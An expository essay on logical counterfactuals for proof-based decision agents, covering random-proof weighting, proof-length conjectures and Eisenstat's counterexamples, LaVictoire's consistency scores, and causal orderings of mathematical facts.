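The workshop therefore tried a weaker test, which counted a theory as "locally consistent" if it had no short proof of a contradiction. PA with a false claim about the billionth digit of pi could pass. But with this test the process can get stuck. Suppose "short" means at most 100 lines. Adding some sentence X to the theory might lead to a contradiction in 60 lines, and adding its negation to one in 70, so neither addition is allowed. Together the two proofs refute the theory itself, since either X or its negation must hold, but the combined proof has at least 130 lines, so the theory had passed the test. The participants considered adjusting the probabilities retroactively whenever this happened, but gave up the idea because they couldn't see how to guarantee that the probability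 of each statement would settle down instead of oscillating.

Their next attempt assigned each theory a quality. A local consistency constraint is a small requirement, such as that a theory containing X and "X implies Y" must also contain Y. The quality of a theory is the probability that it satisfies a constraint drawn at random from a fixed distribution over all such constraints. Theories must be complete, meaning that they contain each sentence or its negation, but they may be inconsistent. Consistent theories satisfy every constraint, so they have quality 1. The quality of a statement is the highest quality of any theory that includes it.

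This suggests a definition of logical counterfactuals in which A counterfactually implies B if "A and B" has the same quality as A. Roughly, the most consistent theory that includes A also includes B. Unfortunately, PA then counterfactually implies both that PA is consistent and that PA is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so one can add either statement to PA without creating a contradiction. Both resulting theories have quality 1, as does PA.

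The definition goes wrong because several theories can tie for the highest quality, and it only requires that one of them contain B. Lewis's account of counterfactuals requires B to hold in all the closest worlds. A similar definition would block both conclusions about PA, since neither statement is in all the best theories, but it would not help much with the banknotes. A theory that contains PA and the false statement "A() = 10" has to violate some constraint. The violation could be somewhere in the long calculation of A(), which would keep the natural payoff, or in the few steps that lead from the agent's action to the payoff. Which violation lowers the theory's quality less depends on the distribution over constraints, and someone would have to choose that distribution so that the best theories keep the natural payoff.

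### Drawing proofs at random

Slepnev then returned to the difference between natural and spurious proofs. He thought that natural counterfactuals look right because their proofs don't rely on fully simulating the agent. A simulation takes many steps, so perhaps the agent could tell the two kinds of proof apart by their length.

The obvious method is to give each conditional a probability that depends on the length of its proof. This fails if the world is complicated, because all the relevant proofs may be long and every payoff would then be improbable. Slepnev therefore compared each conditional only with its rivals. Suppose that the conditionals for the different payoffs of one action have proofs of lengths L1, L2 and so on, and that a proof of length L has weight w(L). The first payoff then gets the probability

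w(L1) / (w(L1) + w(L2) + ...).

This looked to Slepnev like Bayes' theorem, so he searched for a random process that would make it a real application of the theorem. The process he found is simple:

1. Generate random proofs in PA, with longer ones less likely, and throw out the invalid ones.
2. Keep those that prove "A() = a implies U() = u" for the action a in question and any payoff u.
3. Let P(U() = u | A() = a) be the share of these that end at the payoff u.

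Slepnev pictures a theorem of the form "X implies Y" as an arrow from X to Y. Drawing a random proof then means drawing a random arrow, and some arrows start from false statements. The probability of ten dollars given "A() = 10" is the chance that an arrow from "A() = 10" ends at "U() = 10", given that it ends at some payoff.

If W(a, u) is the total weight of all valid proofs that action a yields u, the definition reads

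P(U() = u | A() = a) = W(a, u) / (W(a, u₁) + W(a, u₂) + ...),

where the sum in the denominator covers every payoff. The total weight has to be finite, and this is where the 2010 proposal, with its weight of one divided by the length of an assumption, had gone wrong. A weight of 2^-L avoids the problem if proofs are strings of zeros and ones and no complete proof is the beginning of another. Someone who writes down zeros and ones by tossing a fair coin then produces a given proof of length L with probability 2^-L, and the probabilities of all the proofs cannot add up to more than 1.

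The shares for one action sum to 1 because the numerators for all the payoffs add up to the denominator. This only requires PA to prove at least one payoff for the action. PA proves every payoff for an action that the agent doesn't take, so the ratio is defined in the case where the ordinary conditional probability was zero divided by zero.

The true payoff of the action the agent takes gets probability 1. If A() = 5 and U() = 5, a proof of "A() = 5 implies U() = 7" would let PA prove U() = 7, making PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, W(5, u) is zero for every u other than 5. Slepnev considered these two properties good signs, but neither determines whether the natural payoff gets most of the weight for an untaken action.

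The shares also don't measure how likely a statement is to be true. For the two statements that a digit of pi is even and that it is odd, the same method gives probability 1 to the true one, because the false one has no proof. Within PA alone, the shares are therefore useful only for ranking statements that are all provable. To get uncertainty about facts like the digits of pi, Slepnev later mixed proofs from several theories, some inconsistent, in an algorithm he called UDT1.5.

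Slepnev saw a resemblance to how people reason about unproved statements. Someone expects to find a proof by a certain method, tries the obvious proofs without success, and lowers the probability they assign to the statement. Slepnev compared this to Bayesian updating on observed proofs. In the banknote case, the agent's estimate of the shares changes as the search goes on, but PA and the two programs fix the shares themselves.

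An agent can compute the shares to any precision from finitely many proofs. It can list all the strings in order of length and stop once the total weight of the remaining strings is small compared with the weight of the relevant proofs already found. Slepnev concluded that it is easy to write a decision algorithm that approximately maximizes expected payoff with these probabilities. Running the algorithm is hard, though, because a proof of 20 bits turns up about once in a million random draws, and one of 200 bits about once in 10^60.

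### The two banknotes in numbers

Take a program that returns 5, and suppose that someone else computes what the untaken ten-dollar note is worth by this measure. Let the weight be 2^-L, and let PA have one proof for each of two payoffs. The natural proof that the ten yields 10 has length 20. A spurious proof that it yields 0 has length 30. Real proofs would be far longer, but only the difference between the lengths matters. The natural proof weighs 2^10 = 1,024 times as much as the spurious one, so

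P(U() = 10 | A() = 10) = 1,024 / 1,025 ≈ 0.999,

and the expected payoff is about 9.99. That is close to what people would say about the untaken note.

If the spurious proof has length 18 instead, it has four times the weight of the natural one. The natural payoff then has a probability of one fifth, and taking the ten has an expected payoff of 2. An agent that uses these expected payoffs takes the five, which pays 5.

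| Length of the spurious proof | Probability of the natural payoff | Expected payoff of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.999 | 9.99 |
| 22 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Slepnev thought that the algorithm, when restricted to PA, seemed to give the same answers as the earlier proof-search agents. The case with length 18 shows how it can differ from his own 2010 agent. That agent acts on the largest payoff it can prove, so a proof that taking the ten-dollar note yields nothing does not affect its choice. Such a proof can change the choice of an agent that averages over proofs. That agent can find the natural proof, give it a fifth of the weight and leave the ten-dollar note, even though PA has proved nothing false.

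Allowing only one spurious payoff is a simplification. As soon as PA proves that A() is not 10, it can prove every payoff for the ten in a few more lines. Suppose that the agent considers the payoffs 0, 5 and 10, that the natural proof has weight n, and that the refutation of A() = 10 adds the same weight s to each payoff. The expected payoff of the ten is then

(10n + 15s) / (n + 3s).

This is 10 when s is zero and falls towards 5, the average of the three payoffs, as s grows. It always stays above 5, so the agent takes the ten however short the spurious proofs are. But suppose the agent also considers a payoff of 1, which U() never returns. The formula becomes (10n + 16s) / (n + 4s). If the spurious proofs are two bits shorter than the natural one, so that s = 4n, the result is about 4.35 and the agent takes the five. Without the extra payoff, the same proof lengths give about 5.38. The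 decision therefore depends on which irrelevant payoffs the agent considers.

Spurious proofs of large payoffs can also distort the average. In a notation that allows powers, "10^1000" takes only a few more symbols than "10^6", so a spurious proof of the larger payoff has slightly less weight but contributes vastly more to the average. The expected payoff is therefore meaningful only if the agent knows in advance that U() cannot return more than some limit.

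The measure is also additive in a narrower sense than an ordinary probability. It is additive only over exact payoffs, and a proof that taking the ten yields at least 5 adds nothing to it. *Counterfactual Induction*, a later attempt to build proof-length counterfactuals into a logical inductor, had to replace probability distributions with more general assignments it calls "valuations".

### What keeps a spurious proof long

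Slepnev's idea handles proofs that run the agent, because a full record of the agent's run is longer than any proof the agent examines before it acts. If the agent searches up to length 1,000 and the natural proof has length 200, the natural proof outweighs any such record by a factor of at least 2^800. The natural proof still outweighs these records in a more complicated world, as long as the agent searches until it has found the natural proof.

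The same reasoning explains why some false suppositions are easier to handle than others. In the discussion under the workshop notes, a reader asked how the predictor could calculate what an agent would have done if 1 = 0. The reply was that "the billionth digit of pi is even" is different because refuting it takes a very long proof, while there may be a much shorter proof of what the agent would do if it were true. A natural proof can therefore outweigh everything that follows from the contradiction. The refutation of 1 = 0 is very short, so every payoff follows almost immediately, and the shares depend mostly on how many symbols it takes to write each payoff.

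But some spurious proofs don't run the agent. The Löbian ones use the agent's source code and the fact that it would act on a certain proof, so their length needn't grow with the agent's running time. A long calculation in the better branch of U(), as in cousin_it's variant, lengthens only the natural proof. In the banknote example above, suppose such a calculation lengthens the natural proof from 20 to 50. The spurious proof of length 30 then weighs about a million times as much as the natural one, and the ten-dollar note is valued at a thousandth of a cent, even though the calculation ends and the branch still pays 10.

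It is less clear that a Löbian proof exists against this agent. Demski and Garrabrant's agent took the five if it found any proof that the five was worth more. Here PA would have to show that a proof of "A() = 10 implies U() = 0" makes the agent return 5, which is true only if the proof is short enough to outweigh all the natural ones. So PA would also have to rule out natural proofs of about that length or less. Checking every candidate would take a far longer proof than the Löbian one. cousin_it had raised much the same difficulty for traps against agents that stop at the first usable proof. This makes a trap harder to build, but it doesn't rule out a shorter argument. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes an agent with a more elaborate search rule, for which an unwanted conditional has a short proof and its rival has only long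 ones.

Nesov's chicken rule would remove the spurious proofs of both kinds. But under that rule no action has two provable payoffs, so every share is 0 or 1, and the measure is no longer needed to choose between payoffs within PA.

### How much depends on the proof system

The many standard proof systems for PA all prove the same theorems, so logicians usually don't care which one they use. The random-proof measure depends on the choice, because the same theorem can have a short proof in one system and a long one in another. Suppose that a designer adds an abbreviation that shortens the spurious proof in the example from 30 to 18 but doesn't shorten the natural one. The value of the ten-dollar note falls from 9.99 to 2, and the agent takes the five. The abbreviation doesn't change which theorems are provable, and nothing in A() or U() determines whether the designer should include it.

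The agent's decision depends on the difference between two proof lengths, so changing the proof system can change the decision. In the example with one spurious proof, the difference between 19 and 21 decides which banknote the agent takes, and a translation between proof systems can easily add more than two symbols. The difference matters just as much if both proofs are a million symbols longer. The standard answer to a similar complaint about measures of complexity based on an object's shortest description therefore doesn't help here. That answer is that a change of language alters the length of every description by at most a fixed amount, which matters less and less as the objects become larger.

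The exact weight function matters less in this example. With 10^-L in place of 2^-L, the natural proof of length 20 would have ten billion times the weight of the spurious one of length 30, and a hundredth of the weight of the one of length 18. The probabilities become more extreme, but the agent makes the same choices because the shorter proof has more weight under both functions. With a steep enough weight function, the measure reduces to the rule that the conditional with the shortest proof is the right one.

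A designer could try to choose a proof system in which natural proofs are short, but this requires knowing which proofs are natural, and the measure was supposed to determine that.

### Probabilities that depend on their own use

The first calculation with the banknotes assumed that someone else was evaluating a program that always returns 5. The result changes if the agent evaluates itself. Suppose it values the ten at 9.99 and therefore takes it. Then "A() = 10 implies U() = 0" is false, and PA has no proof of it of any length. So an agent that follows the measure can never be in the situation with the proof of length 30. It can be in the situation with the proof of length 18, where it values the ten at 2, and the spurious proof is valid because the agent takes the five.

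An agent that acts on its proofs therefore cannot be left with a spurious proof that makes the untaken action look better than the one it takes, but it can be left with one that makes the untaken action look worse. It will never discover this second kind of mistake from its results, because it expected 5 from the five-dollar note and got 5, and every theorem it used was true.

In 2014 a commenter in a LessWrong discussion of logical uncertainty argued more generally that an agent's decisions control some logical facts, especially the output of its own program, so the agent partly controls its uncertainty about them. Any correct definition of the probabilities would then have to depend on what the agent was going to do with them. The commenter mentioned self-fulfilling spurious proofs as a related case, and suspected that one shouldn't use probabilities to represent this kind of uncertainty,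 but had "no clue" what to use instead.

The comment compared the problem to the absent-minded driver, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A driver's route has two exits that look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. In the usual version he gets 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for driving past both. He always reaches the first exit, and if he drives on with probability p at each exit, he reaches the second with probability p. When he is at an exit, one common way of counting gives a probability of 1 / (1 + p) that it is the first. This is 1 if he always leaves and one half if he never does. He can't use this probability as a fixed input to his decision, because it depends on what he decides.

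Another participant agreed that the probability of an outcome given a single action has no place in such a decision, and proposed to use the probability of an outcome given a strategy. For the driver this works well. The strategy of driving on with probability p has the expected payoff

4p(1 − p) + p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. The driver never needs to know which exit he is at. The participant thought that he may still have a probability for being at the first exit, given his information, and that this probability simply doesn't enter his decision in the usual way. In support of the proposal, the participant cited Savage's theorem, which derives probabilities from an agent's preferences. The theorem requires probabilities for the things that determine the outcome, and in this problem the strategy determines it.

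The first commenter doubted that Savage's theorem applied. In Savage's framework, an action assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. If "I am at the second exit" is a state, it is unclear what consequence the strategy of always exiting should assign to it, since a driver with that strategy never gets there. The other participant suggested that the state should include only the starting position and a description of the game, but wasn't sure what would justify excluding the individual exits as states. The commenter also objected that a randomized strategy leads to a lottery rather than a definite consequence. One can treat the dice as part of the world, but the theorem might then give them probabilities other than the intended ones. And if one specifies the intended probabilities by hand, one might as well specify the utilities too.

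These objections concern randomized strategies, but the agent with the two banknotes doesn't randomize, and for that agent the proposal has a simpler defect. A() takes no input and returns one value, so its strategy is just that value, and the probability of a payoff given the strategy of taking the ten is again P(U() = u | A() = 10). The driver can put p = 1/2 into his formula even if he is certain to choose 2/3, because the game's description leaves p as a variable. U() contains the agent's full program where that variable would be, so the agent still has to decide which proofs about A() = 10 to count and how much weight to give each.

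## Shorter proofs and truer sentences, 2015

The simplest rule for weighing proofs is to compare only the shortest one on each side. In May 2015 the participants in a MIRI workshop on decision theory tried to refute such a rule and failed, and Scott Garrabrant wrote it up as an informal conjecture:

If the shortest proof of "X implies Y" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "X implies not Y", then Y is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of X.

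Most of the participants had expected it to be false. After many failed attempts at a counterexample they started calling it the "Trolljecture".

For the two banknotes, the conjecture gives the natural answer. "A() = 10 implies U() = 10" follows in a few lines from the first branch of U(). The obvious proof of "A() = 10 implies U() ≠ 10" shows that A() is not 10 by going through the agent's whole run. The rule also avoids one difficulty with Slepnev's random proofs. It compares ten dollars only with "not ten dollars", so it doesn't matter which irrelevant payoffs the agent considers.

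### Three undefined terms

Garrabrant deliberately left three terms informal. The first was "legitimate counterfactual consequence". Formally defining it would solve many open problems in decision theory, so he could only give examples. "P = NP" is a legitimate consequence of the claim that computers can quickly solve 3SAT, one of the hardest problems in NP, but "P ≠ NP" is not, whether or not the claim is true. In Newcomb's problem, "the box is empty" is a legitimate consequence of "I take both boxes", even for someone who takes only one.

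The second term, "much shorter", could mean that the longer proof's length exceeds some computable function of the shorter proof's length. But then no single pair of sentences could refute the conjecture, because its defenders could always choose a faster-growing function. Garrabrant suggested reading "much shorter" as "half as long" until someone found a counterexample.

He also didn't say which proof system determines the length of a proof. Suppose PA cannot prove "X implies not Y" but a stronger system proves it in a few lines, and this short proof is why people reject Y as a consequence of X. Garrabrant didn't want to count this as a refutation.

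The conjecture states only a sufficient condition, and the converse is false. One reader gave the example of the false equation 52 × 63 = 3126. If it were true, 51 × 63 would presumably be 63 less, or 3063. But a short multiplication shows that 51 × 63 is 3213, so the proofs on both sides are short and the conjecture does not apply.

### A payoff that depends on arithmetic

Sam Eisenstat, who was also at the workshop, soon found a counterexample. He simplified it in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*. The world's program U() works as follows:

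- if A() = 1 and PA is consistent, return 10;
- if A() = 1 and PA is inconsistent, return 0;
- if A() = 2, return 5.

The agent's program A() searches for one particular theorem:

- if PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10", return 1;
- otherwise, return 2.

Like Slepnev's agent of 2011, both programs can only run with a halting oracle. Since PA is consistent, action 1 would naturally pay 10.

But PA proves that action 1 pays nothing. The argument, in a slightly shortened form, goes like this:

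1. Suppose that A() = 1.
2. The agent returns 1 only if its search succeeds. So PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10".
3. A proof is a finite object that PA can check, so PA also proves that the search succeeds, and therefore that A() = 1.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together mean that PA proves "U() = 10".
5. U() returns 10 only if PA is consistent. So PA proves its own consistency.
6. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is therefore inconsistent.
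7. So U() = 0.

PA can carry out all these steps, including the appeal to Gödel's theorem. It therefore proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 0". If it also proved "A() = 1 implies U() = 10", the agent would take action 1, PA would prove both payoffs, and PA would be inconsistent. So PA does not prove the second statement, and the agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

Only one of the two conditionals has a proof, so the difference in proof length is as large as it can be. The conjecture therefore implies that the agent would get 0 if it took action 1. By the same reasoning, PA would be inconsistent if the agent took action 1, even though the agent's choice cannot affect arithmetic. Eisenstat allows that people may be unsure of the payoff of 10 and might prefer to divide their belief between 10 and 0, but he finds it surprising that a notion of counterfactuals should be certain of 0, the less intuitive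 answer.

This mistake differs from the ones that proof-search agents made with the banknotes, where the bad conditionals were true because PA could refute their antecedents. Here PA cannot refute "A() = 1". PA proves that A() = 1 if and only if PA is inconsistent, so a refutation would prove PA's own consistency. The chicken rule, which has an agent take any action that PA proves it won't take, therefore never applies.

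Benja Fallenstein had described a similar problem for an agent whose search has the same effect as the chicken rule. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, in which case it pays nothing. A program that returns 1 gets 10. Fallenstein's agent takes action 2, because PA proves that the agent would take action 1 only if PA had proved that it wouldn't. In both examples, each action has exactly one provable payoff, so the agent can't tell that it is missing something, as it could if it found no payoff for an action.

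### From the act back to its cause

Eisenstat traces the error to the second line of the proof, which supposes that the agent takes action 1 and concludes that the search succeeded. Because the search causes the action, this inference runs from an effect back to its cause. It is logically valid, but people don't reason this way when they ask what would happen if the agent acted differently.

Models of ordinary causation have a standard way to prevent such inferences. A Bayesian network represents variables as points and direct influences as arrows between them. To work out what would happen if a variable had another value, one cuts the arrows leading into it, sets the value, and lets the change spread only along the arrows leading out. Suppose a barometer shows low pressure and it is raining. To set the needle to "high", one cuts the arrow from air pressure to the needle, so the rain continues.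 Eisenstat concluded that nobody had a good equivalent for logic, where "implies" has no arrows to cut.

One response is that counterfactuals depend on what the reasoner knows. People know that PA is consistent, so for them action 1 yields 10. PA can't prove its own consistency, so someone who reasons only in PA should perhaps expect 0. Eisenstat considered this when he first posted the example and wasn't satisfied. A reasoner who doesn't know whether PA is consistent should have no opinion about what action 1 yields, but PA proves a definite, wrong answer. Another commenter suggested that the agent might consistently think of its own free choice as making arithmetic inconsistent, though he mostly didn't believe this.

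The example also works if the agent searches only proofs up to length n. The seven-line argument still holds, and its length grows only with the logarithm of n, because it has to write out n but doesn't have to run the search. If n is a million, that takes seven digits. No proof of "A() = 1 implies U() = 10" can have length n or less, because the agent would find it and take action 1, and PA would then have proved two different payoffs for an action the agent takes. PA does prove this sensible conditional with a longer proof, because it can run the agent, establish that A() = 2, and conclude that "A() = 1" implies anything.

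So the wrong conditional has a short proof and the right one has only long proofs. Slepnev had hoped in 2013 that natural proofs would be short because they don't simulate the agent, and that spurious proofs would be long because they do. In Eisenstat's example, the sensible conditional is provable only because the agent doesn't take action 1, and the misleading proof is the one that avoids simulating the agent.

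### A score for inconsistent assumptions

People who reject the payoff of 0 do so because they believe PA is consistent, and they can then easily see from U() that action 1 yields 10. This is close to the situation Garrabrant had in mind when he left the proof system open. Patrick LaVictoire, another MIRI researcher, worked out a fix with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later workshop. They turned everything the reasoner relies on into an explicit assumption, even if the assumptions contradict each other.

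Let S be the assumed axioms, and let d(Y) be the length of the shortest proof of Y from S, or infinity if there is none. The score of Y is

d(not Y) / (d(not Y) + d(Y)).

If S is consistent and proves Y, then d(not Y) is infinite and the score counts as 1. If S is inconsistent, it proves both Y and not Y, and the score depends on the lengths of the two proofs. If the proof of Y has length 100 and the proof of not Y has length 9,900, Y scores 9,900 / 10,000 = 0.99.

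To apply this to Eisenstat's example, one assumes PA, the consistency of PA, and A() = 1. These assumptions contradict each other, but the contradiction takes a while to derive. "U() = 10" follows almost at once from the code of U(). As far as LaVictoire could see, a proof of "U() = 0" has to use Gödel's theorem. The payoff of 10 therefore scores close to 1 and the payoff of 0 close to 0, which is the intuitive result.

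LaVictoire was right to put "probability" in quotation marks. Suppose the shortest contradiction from S has length 6,000, Y has a proof of length 3,000, Z has one of length 2,000, and the three proofs are unrelated. The shortest proofs of the negations of Y and Z then go through the contradiction and have length about 6,000.

- Y scores 6,000 / 9,000, or about 0.67.
- "Y and Z" has a proof of length 5,000 and scores 6,000 / 11,000, or about 0.55.
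- "Y and not Z" has a proof of length about 6,000, and its negation one of length 2,000. It scores 2,000 / 8,000, or 0.25.

The last two statements divide Y into two cases, so their probabilities should add up to the probability of Y. They add up to about 0.80 instead. Incompatible payoffs can also score about two thirds each, so an agent that multiplied payoffs by scores and added the results would not get an expected payoff. The scores are approximately additive if Y, Z or the negation of either has a proof much shorter than the shortest contradiction, or if there is a short enough proof of Z from Y.

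The score also becomes less informative as the contradiction gets easier to find. If the shortest contradiction has N lines, any sentence follows in one more line, so every score lies between 1 / (N + 2) and (N + 1) / (N + 2), or between 0.1 and 0.9 for N = 8. LaVictoire thought this might be an advantage, because a mathematician can reason with some confidence about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, but hardly about what would follow if 1 + 1 were 3. He also gave an example that fits less well. Before Bertrand Russell found his paradox, mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently in a set theory from which a contradiction follows in a few lines. The time it took someone to notice the contradiction mattered to them, but the score measures only the length of the written contradiction.

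LaVictoire's revised conjecture was that the correct counterfactuals are those with a high score, provided that S includes enough assumptions about the reliability of PA. Eisenstat found a counterexample to this too, using the assumption that everything PA proves is true, which is slightly stronger than consistency.

Take a statement X that is hard to settle, so that neither X nor its negation has a proof shorter than some length L. X might say that a certain remote digit of pi is even. The world pays as follows:

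- if the agent takes action 1 and X is true, 10;
- if the agent takes action 1 and X is false, 0;
- if the agent takes action 2, 5.

The agent takes action 1 if PA has a proof shorter than L that action 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. No such proof exists, because it would quickly settle X, so the agent takes action 2.

Assume that A() = 1. Then the search succeeded, so PA proves that action 1 yields 10. Everything PA proves is true, so action 1 does yield 10. This proof takes only a few lines and works whether X is true or false. "U() = 0" has no comparably short proof, because proving it requires either showing that X is false or finding the contradiction in the assumptions. Suppose that the digit is odd. Action 1 would naturally yield 0, but if the proofs of "U() = 10" and "U() = 0" have lengths 100 and 9,900, "U() = 10" scores 0.99.

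For a digit of pi, the extra assumption is unnecessary. If the digit were odd, PA could prove it by calculation. So if PA is consistent and proves that the digit is even, then the digit is even, and LaVictoire's own assumption implies that a short proof of the wrong payoff exists.

LaVictoire added a note that his version had also failed. The proof fails at the same step as the earlier one, the step from the action back to the search. Eisenstat later said the example was not deep, since it is easy to produce statements that are hard to evaluate. One reader still considered LaVictoire's score the best candidate for an objective measure. If an agent supposes that it cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma, it should also suppose that a closely related program cooperates, and this seems to require reasoning a short way back from the action to the mathematical facts behind it. Replacing the agent's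 source code wherever it occurs would avoid this backward step, but it would miss a differently written program that decides by checking the same facts.

### Which mathematical facts come first

If backward inference is the problem, one could try to arrange mathematical facts in a causal order. In Eisenstat's first example, the consistency of PA would come before the agent's action, so supposing a different action would not change whether PA is consistent.

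Proofs do not supply such an order. After the workshop, one participant checked whether "PA proves that X implies Y" behaves like causal dependence, using three axioms for causal counterfactuals that David Galles and Judea Pearl published in 1998. Two hold: supposing X makes X true, and if X brings about W, then adding W to the supposition changes nothing. The third, reversibility, can fail. It requires that if X and W together bring about Y, and X and Y together bring about W, then X alone brings about Y. Let X be the statement that two programs always return the same output, W that the first returns 1, and Y that the second returns 1. Given X, W and Y imply each other, but X alone implies neither. In the discussion, a reader argued that this failure was a good thing, because a causal loop can have more than one stable state.

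Garrabrant studied the general idea in *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds*. A world, in his sense, is any set of arithmetical sentences, consistent or not, and the actual world is the set of all true ones. He supposes that there is a correct function C that takes a sentence X to the world C(X) that would obtain if X were true. X belongs to C(X), and if X is in fact true, C(X) is the actual world. There are two obvious ways to produce such a function:

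- give every world a score and let C(X) be the best world that contains X;
- place the sentences on a graph with arrows and no loops, and require every difference between C(X) and the actual world to spread from X along the arrows.

The measure of theory quality that the 2013 workshop tried is an example of the first method, and cutting arrows is an example of the second. Garrabrant proves that the two methods can produce exactly the same functions. He also proves that both fail in exactly one case, which he calls a nontrivial cycle. In the simplest such cycle, X holds in the world of Y and Y holds in the world of X, but the two worlds differ. A score can't produce this cycle, because both worlds contain X and Y, so each was a candidate when the other was chosen and would have to score worse than the other.

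Given the theorem, one could rule out both methods at once by finding two sentences that are clearly consequences of each other but lead to different worlds. The outputs of two differently written programs that provably return the same value are nearly such a pair, since each output seems to follow from the other. They would form a nontrivial cycle only if supposing the first output changed something that supposing the second did not. Garrabrant left it open whether the correct counterfactuals contain such a cycle. The theorem doesn't help find the right score or graph. A commenter said that Lewis had also ranked worlds, and that Pearl had objected that the ranking was arbitrary and preferred to start from the causal structure.

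A year later, *A new proposal for logical counterfactuals* suggested treating proof length as a kind of time. A proof of length k is an observation at time k, and influence can only spread forward. The proposal combines this with a technique called censoring, which enforces consistency while one draws conclusions step by step from axioms that may be inconsistent. In the banknote example, supposing that A() = 10 leads to U() = 10 long before anything reveals that A() = 5.

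In a conversation copied into the comments in August 2016, Eisenstat agreed that it made intuitive sense to treat some facts as prior to others, but he was pessimistic about a general definition. An objective order would have to settle whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122, and it seemed absurd to him that there should be a fact about this. The order also can't depend only on how probable the agent thinks various statements are. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent can see whether the million is there, but it still has to consider what would follow if the opposite were true.

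Another participant, Daniel Satanove, objected that proof length suits only agents that search through all proofs in order of length. One could just as well delay every theorem of the form a + b = c by one step and get a different time order. He thought the order should describe how a particular agent learns theorems rather than be a property of mathematics.

One can choose an order that puts the agent's decision first and lets it influence everything else. Eisenstat said this works wherever proof-search agents work but fails on his own example, because it treats everything that provably follows from an action as an effect of that action. An order based on proof length in PA doesn't help there either, because PA never proves its own consistency, so the order never places PA's consistency before the action.

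Abram Demski wrote about the same idea in *Logical Time*, though he meant it as an aid to intuition and did not want anyone to formalize it. He describes a case in which the order misleads the agent. A predictor with a stronger logic than the agent's can have a shorter proof of what the agent will do. In the agent's own order, the prediction comes before the decision, so the agent concludes that it can't influence the prediction. From outside, it is clear that agents do better if they act as though they can influence it.

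### Adding true sentences to a false one

In July 2015 Garrabrant proposed a construction that gives probabilities to sentences in the counterfactual world instead of making each one true or false. He thought probabilities would avoid sharp boundaries. Sentences closely connected with the false assumption would follow it, and more remote ones would gradually return to their actual truth values.

The construction adapts a logical prior due to Demski, which builds theories out of randomly drawn sentences. Each sentence has a weight that halves with every additional symbol of a binary code. To find out what would be the case if X were true, one proceeds as follows:

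1. Start with a theory that contains only X.
2. Draw a sentence at random according to the weights.
3. Add it to the theory if it is true of the natural numbers and consistent with what the theory already contains. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 forever.

The probability of Y given X is the probability that Y follows from the finished theory. X can be a false statement such as A() = 10, because the theory starts out without arithmetic, and X contradicts arithmetic but not pure logic.

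These are real probabilities, unlike LaVictoire's scores. For any sentence Y, either Y or its negation is true, and the procedure eventually draws the true one. It adds that sentence to the theory unless the theory already disproves it. So, with probability 1, the finished theory is consistent and settles every sentence.

Suppose that the agent takes the five-dollar note, so that A() = 5 and U() = 5, and that we want to know what would happen if A() = 10. Let there be only two other true sentences to draw, "U() = A()" with weight 1/8 and "U() = 5" with weight 1/16, and take it for granted that 5 and 10 are different numbers. Each sentence is consistent with A() = 10, but they are not consistent with it together. Whichever comes first keeps the other out. "U() = A()" comes first with probability

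(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/16) = 2/3.

In that case U() = 10, and otherwise U() = 5. The expected payoff of the ten-dollar note is about 8.33, so an agent using this figure would prefer the ten to the five.

The procedure favors the natural payoff here because the rule connecting the payoff with the action is shorter than the bare fact about the payoff, and therefore has more weight. Garrabrant hoped this would hold in general. If there is a simple proof that X implies Y, the procedure will probably accept the simple true sentences the proof needs before it reaches a complicated sentence like Y. He noted that this works in only one direction, since a simple proof from X to Y gives no reason for X to be probable given Y.

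The material conditional causes a problem again, however. Since A() is not 10, "A() = 10 implies U() = 0" is true, and the procedure can draw it. With a weight of 1/32, it reduces the probability of the natural payoff from 2/3 to 4/7 and the expected payoff to about 7.14. "A() = 10 implies U() = 1,000,000" is also true. If the procedure can draw it instead, with a weight of only 1/1,024, the ten-dollar note has an expected payoff of about 5,190, unless something already in the theory limits what U() can return.

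In a world with a short description, this may do little damage if payoffs have a limit. But if it takes 60 symbols to state how U() works and 40 to state a vacuous conditional about it, the conditional is about a million times as likely to come first. Every other conditional of similar length is equally likely, including the natural one, so the result depends mostly on how many symbols each payoff takes to write.

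Garrabrant saw an advantage over proof length because the construction only checks whether sentences are consistent, and the result is the same in all equivalent proof systems. The weights still depend on the language, though, so an abbreviation can change the probabilities here too.

The finished theory also has to leave out at least one true axiom of PA, because it can't include all of the finitely many axioms used to prove that A() is not 10. Which one it leaves out depends on the order of the draws, so different counterfactual worlds can violate different laws of arithmetic. No program can carry out the procedure, or even approximate it, because no program can recognize all the truths of arithmetic. Garrabrant suggested testing sentences for consistency with PA instead, or with a complete theory drawn at random from a distribution that a program can approximate.

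### Where all reasonable priors agree

A more familiar way to use a logical prior is to condition on the action and compute the expected payoff, as evidential decision theory does. In *A new proposal for logical counterfactuals*, Eisenstat argues that this method gets his first example wrong, whatever the prior. He regards the proof-search agent as a special case of an agent that conditions. The proof-search agent recommends an action if conditioning would recommend it under every reasonable prior, and otherwise recommends nothing. So if the proof-search agent is wrong about a counterfactual, conditioning on any reasonable prior must be wrong about it too.

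The central step is easy to check. Call a prior reasonable if it is coherent, gives probability 1 to every theorem of PA and gives each action a positive probability. PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 0", so

P(A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0) = 0,

and therefore P(U() = 0 | A() = 1) = 1. Nothing else about the prior matters. Suppose that it gives a probability of 0.999 to the consistency of PA. If one holds that probability fixed while supposing that the agent takes action 1, the action is worth 9.99. Conditioning makes it worth nothing, because the agent takes action 1 only in the remaining one case in a thousand, where PA is inconsistent. More confidence in PA doesn't help. A prior that is certain of PA's consistency gives action 1 a probability of zero, and the conditional probability is then undefined.

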